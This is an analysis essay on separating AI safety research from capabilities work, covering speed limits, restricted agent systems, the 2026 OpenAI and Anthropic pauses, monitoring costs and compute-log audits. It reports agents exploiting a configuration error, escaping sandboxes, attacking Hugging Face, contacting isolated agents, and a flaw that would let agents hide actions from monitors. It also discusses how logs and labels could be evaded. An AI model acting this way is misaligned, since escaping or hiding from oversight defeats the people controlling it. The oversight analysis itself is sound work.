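Even an honest company can find it difficult to separate safety work from capabilities research. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that models could cheat. It reinstated the flagged environments only after they were fixed. This was safety work, because training that rewards cheating can produce a model that behaves badly elsewhere. It probably also made the next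 model more capable, since a model learns little of use from a broken task. If such mixed work counted as safety, companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research. But counting it as capabilities research would discourage companies from doing it, because every hour of it would require two more hours of pure alignment work.

Davidson's other idea, a speed limit, avoids the problem of sorting research. A developer would assess how fast its overall AI capabilities could improve while its present safety procedures still worked, and commit to going no faster. If progress is too fast, there may not be time to repeat the tests, get outside approval for important decisions, or let a whistleblower speak up. Interpretability research could continue without restriction as long as its findings did not push progress over the limit. Relabelling research would not get around the limit,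 because it applies to the research's effect on progress.

A speed limit works only if someone can measure the speed. If Anthropic had been subject to a limit of 2, no one could have determined from METR's estimate of about 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3, whether the company was within the limit. A developer could also replace its policy with one that has a higher limit, and Davidson would let it exceed the limit if complying meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

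### Approving only restricted systems

An exception could restrict an agent's tools, which is more reliable than trying to remove its ability to do other research. For example, it might let the agent train small autoencoders but block large training runs, changes to the company's main training code, and internet access.

A model that could itself do only interpretability would not cross any of the current thresholds and would need no exception. A general model in a restricted system may well have crossed one, and its owner must still protect it from theft. In that case, approving the system is an extra safeguard, and this rule is the strictest of the four. It works well with reserved labour, because the restrictions help enforce the purpose the labour is reserved for.

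An inspector can also verify permissions more easily than intentions. To find out whether an agent can start a large training run, the inspector can have it try. Outsiders could do this too if the developer gave them access. IFP recommends that CAISI place its own staff inside leading AI companies, where they could learn about major research projects and how the companies use their unreleased models.

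The obvious way to get around the rule is to widen the permissions bit by bit. OpenAI's project on emergent misalignment involved fine-tuning dozens of models, so an interpretability team could reasonably ask for permission to fine-tune. The team might then ask to train slightly larger models to see whether a result holds up, and the restricted system would gradually become an ordinary research cluster. A cap on the size of training runs would help, as would a ban on taking trained models out of the system. But a cap low enough to stop all useful capabilities research would also stop much interpretability research.

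Agents can also find gaps that the designers missed. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, weaknesses in OpenAI's services and in open-source software had allowed agents to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The agents also found ways to communicate with others they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, but a developer seeking approval for a restricted system would have to test it this way repeatedly.

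### What the 2026 pauses did with safety research

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, which gives some idea of how developers treat safety research when they are worried. The pauses followed security incidents and were not responses to a threshold for automated research.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a safer way to execute code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run for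 longer.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. On 18 August many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment jobs first, but it did not exempt them from the security requirements that applied to all jobs. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experimental runs.

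The September pause was broader. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. An interpretability agent built on one of those models would have had to stop, because it works by using tools. Researchers could still have studied older models, and perhaps the newest ones without tools, though that depends on what OpenAI counted as evaluation.

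OpenAI made no general exception for safety research, but it needed some safety research to end the pause. It had promised to continue the pause until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Teams of AI agents did much of this testing, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. If these agents ran on the models covered by the pause, OpenAI exempted one kind of safety work. OpenAI did not specify which models it used in its statement in The Tribune.

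At Anthropic, the pause directly affected safety work. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, although they were meant to measure how dangerous the models were. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation were running again with new protections, and so was most reinforcement learning.

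In an effort that began in April, before the incidents, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pre-training or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could go back. This resembles IFP's proposal, except that Anthropic acted without a formal threshold. Anthropic was also using interpretability in the investigation, to look for signs of whether the models had known they were on the real internet.

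Both companies chose which jobs to stop mainly by what the jobs could do, such as execute code, reach the internet or practise hacking. OpenAI moved safety jobs up the queue, and both companies put more staff on safety work, but neither let a job run in an unsafe environment just because it had a safety purpose.

### The cost of strict rules to safety research

One objection to strict rules is that they could delay the work needed to lift them. If a developer must stop using its best model until it has better safeguards, but needs that model to develop them, it may be stuck for a long time. The September pause had this problem to a small degree, because OpenAI stopped evaluations but needed tests before it could resume. The problem would be worse during a halt under OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because interpretability agents might be among the best ways to work out which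 safeguards would be adequate.

The usual reply is that safeguards, unlike bans, let the work continue. For example, an interpretability agent can keep working under monitoring like OpenAI's, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

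But monitoring costs something as well. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models that it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, agents could therefore do only

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83%

as much work. Over a year, this is the equivalent of losing nearly nine weeks of the agents' time, which is more than they would lose in an eleven-day pause. Even so, a research team can plan for a steady cost more easily than for a halt of unknown length, and can buy more chips to make up for it. Interpretability research might also reduce the cost, since the detectors depend on knowing what to look for inside a model.

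The reply also assumes that the safeguards exist and work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the same position. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments because it needed several weeks to build a new classifier for them. The missing classifier stopped work in those environments as a ban would have, though this does not refute Anthropic's argument, which was about a wider pause.

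A developer can reduce the delay without weakening any requirement. It can move safety jobs to secure environments first, as OpenAI did. It can also use less capable models for tasks they do well enough, such as describing features or rerunning published experiments, and keep the most dangerous model for work that needs it. If the developer prepares a secure environment for interpretability before a model crosses the threshold, the work may not have to stop.

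### What compute logs could show

Reserving a model for safety would be easier to enforce if outsiders could see what it was doing. For example, a company might reserve 60 chips for experiments by its interpretability agents, which gives them 60 × 168 = 10,080 chip-hours a week. If the company's logs cover 10,000 of those hours, 80 are unaccounted for.

| Logged job | Chip-hours | What the log establishes | What it leaves open |
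|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 3,000 | A finished model processed text and its parameters did not change | What someone will use the recordings for |
| Training autoencoders | 4,000 | Small networks learned to rebuild activations | Whether the features will guide the training of a stronger model |
| Steering with features | 2,000 | A model wrote text while the agent changed its activations | Whether the agent was looking for deception or for better answers |
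| Fine-tuning small models | 1,000 | Some parameters changed | Whether the agent was testing an explanation or a new training method |

The logs would be good evidence that the agents did not spend the week training a leading model. An auditor who knew how many chips there were could also use them to detect a large diversion. If the company had secretly used half the chips for something else, about 5,000 hours would be missing from the logs.

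Small diversions are harder to tell apart from normal use. The 80 missing hours could be idle time between jobs. But Chen and colleagues gave their agents about half an hour on one processor to try out a training method on a small model, so 80 hours would be enough for about 160 such attempts.

An auditor could catch false entries by rerunning some of the jobs. Suppose that the week's log contains 1,000 jobs and that 20 of the entries are false. If the auditor picks 50 jobs at random, each false entry has a 95% chance of escaping, and the chance of catching at least one is about

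1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 150 jobs it would be about 96%. But rerunning a job shows only that the log accurately records what the program did. If an agent fine-tuned a small model to test a new training method, and the company labelled the job "testing an explanation", the rerun would still match the log. To catch the false label, somebody would have to read the code and the agent's plan, and check what the agent did with the result.

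IFP lists several technologies that might let rivals or governments check such records without seeing company secrets. Devices in a data centre could measure things like power use to infer what kind of computing was taking place. Secure mechanisms in the chips could confirm claims about how a company used those chips. An automatic system could rerun a small sample of jobs. A trusted AI inspector could read the sensitive material, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. IFP describes all these technologies as immature and estimates that, even on optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification.

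The first two of these methods are better suited to telling training from inference than safety from capabilities research. The same is true of the figures that IFP wants companies to publish, which would break down their use of computing power into categories such as pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving customers, with no separate category for safety research. A company could add one, but outsiders would then have to trust its labels. An AI inspector that could read code and plans would be better at identifying safety research, if people could trust its judgement.

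Compute logs also record little about what an agent thinks about. While an autoencoder trains, an agent might work out an idea for a new architecture. The log of its own computing would show how many tokens it had written, but someone would have to search its transcripts to find the idea. Anthropic's plan to keep central logs of critical development work and search them with AI could help. OpenAI's monitoring is designed to find things like theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, but an agent that does capabilities research under the wrong label may do none of these.

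Logs can also have gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Agents could have used the flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

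Even complete and accurate logs of the 60 chips would not show how the company uses the findings. Suppose the agents discover which training examples teach a model to reason well and describe them in a two-page report. If the pre-training team reads the report and changes its data, the company's next model improves, and the only trace on the interpretability cluster is a small text file. The company could record who reads the agents' reports and which findings it uses in training. It could also require separate approval before using a finding in a training run, though it would then have to decide how to handle findings that make a model both safer and more capable.
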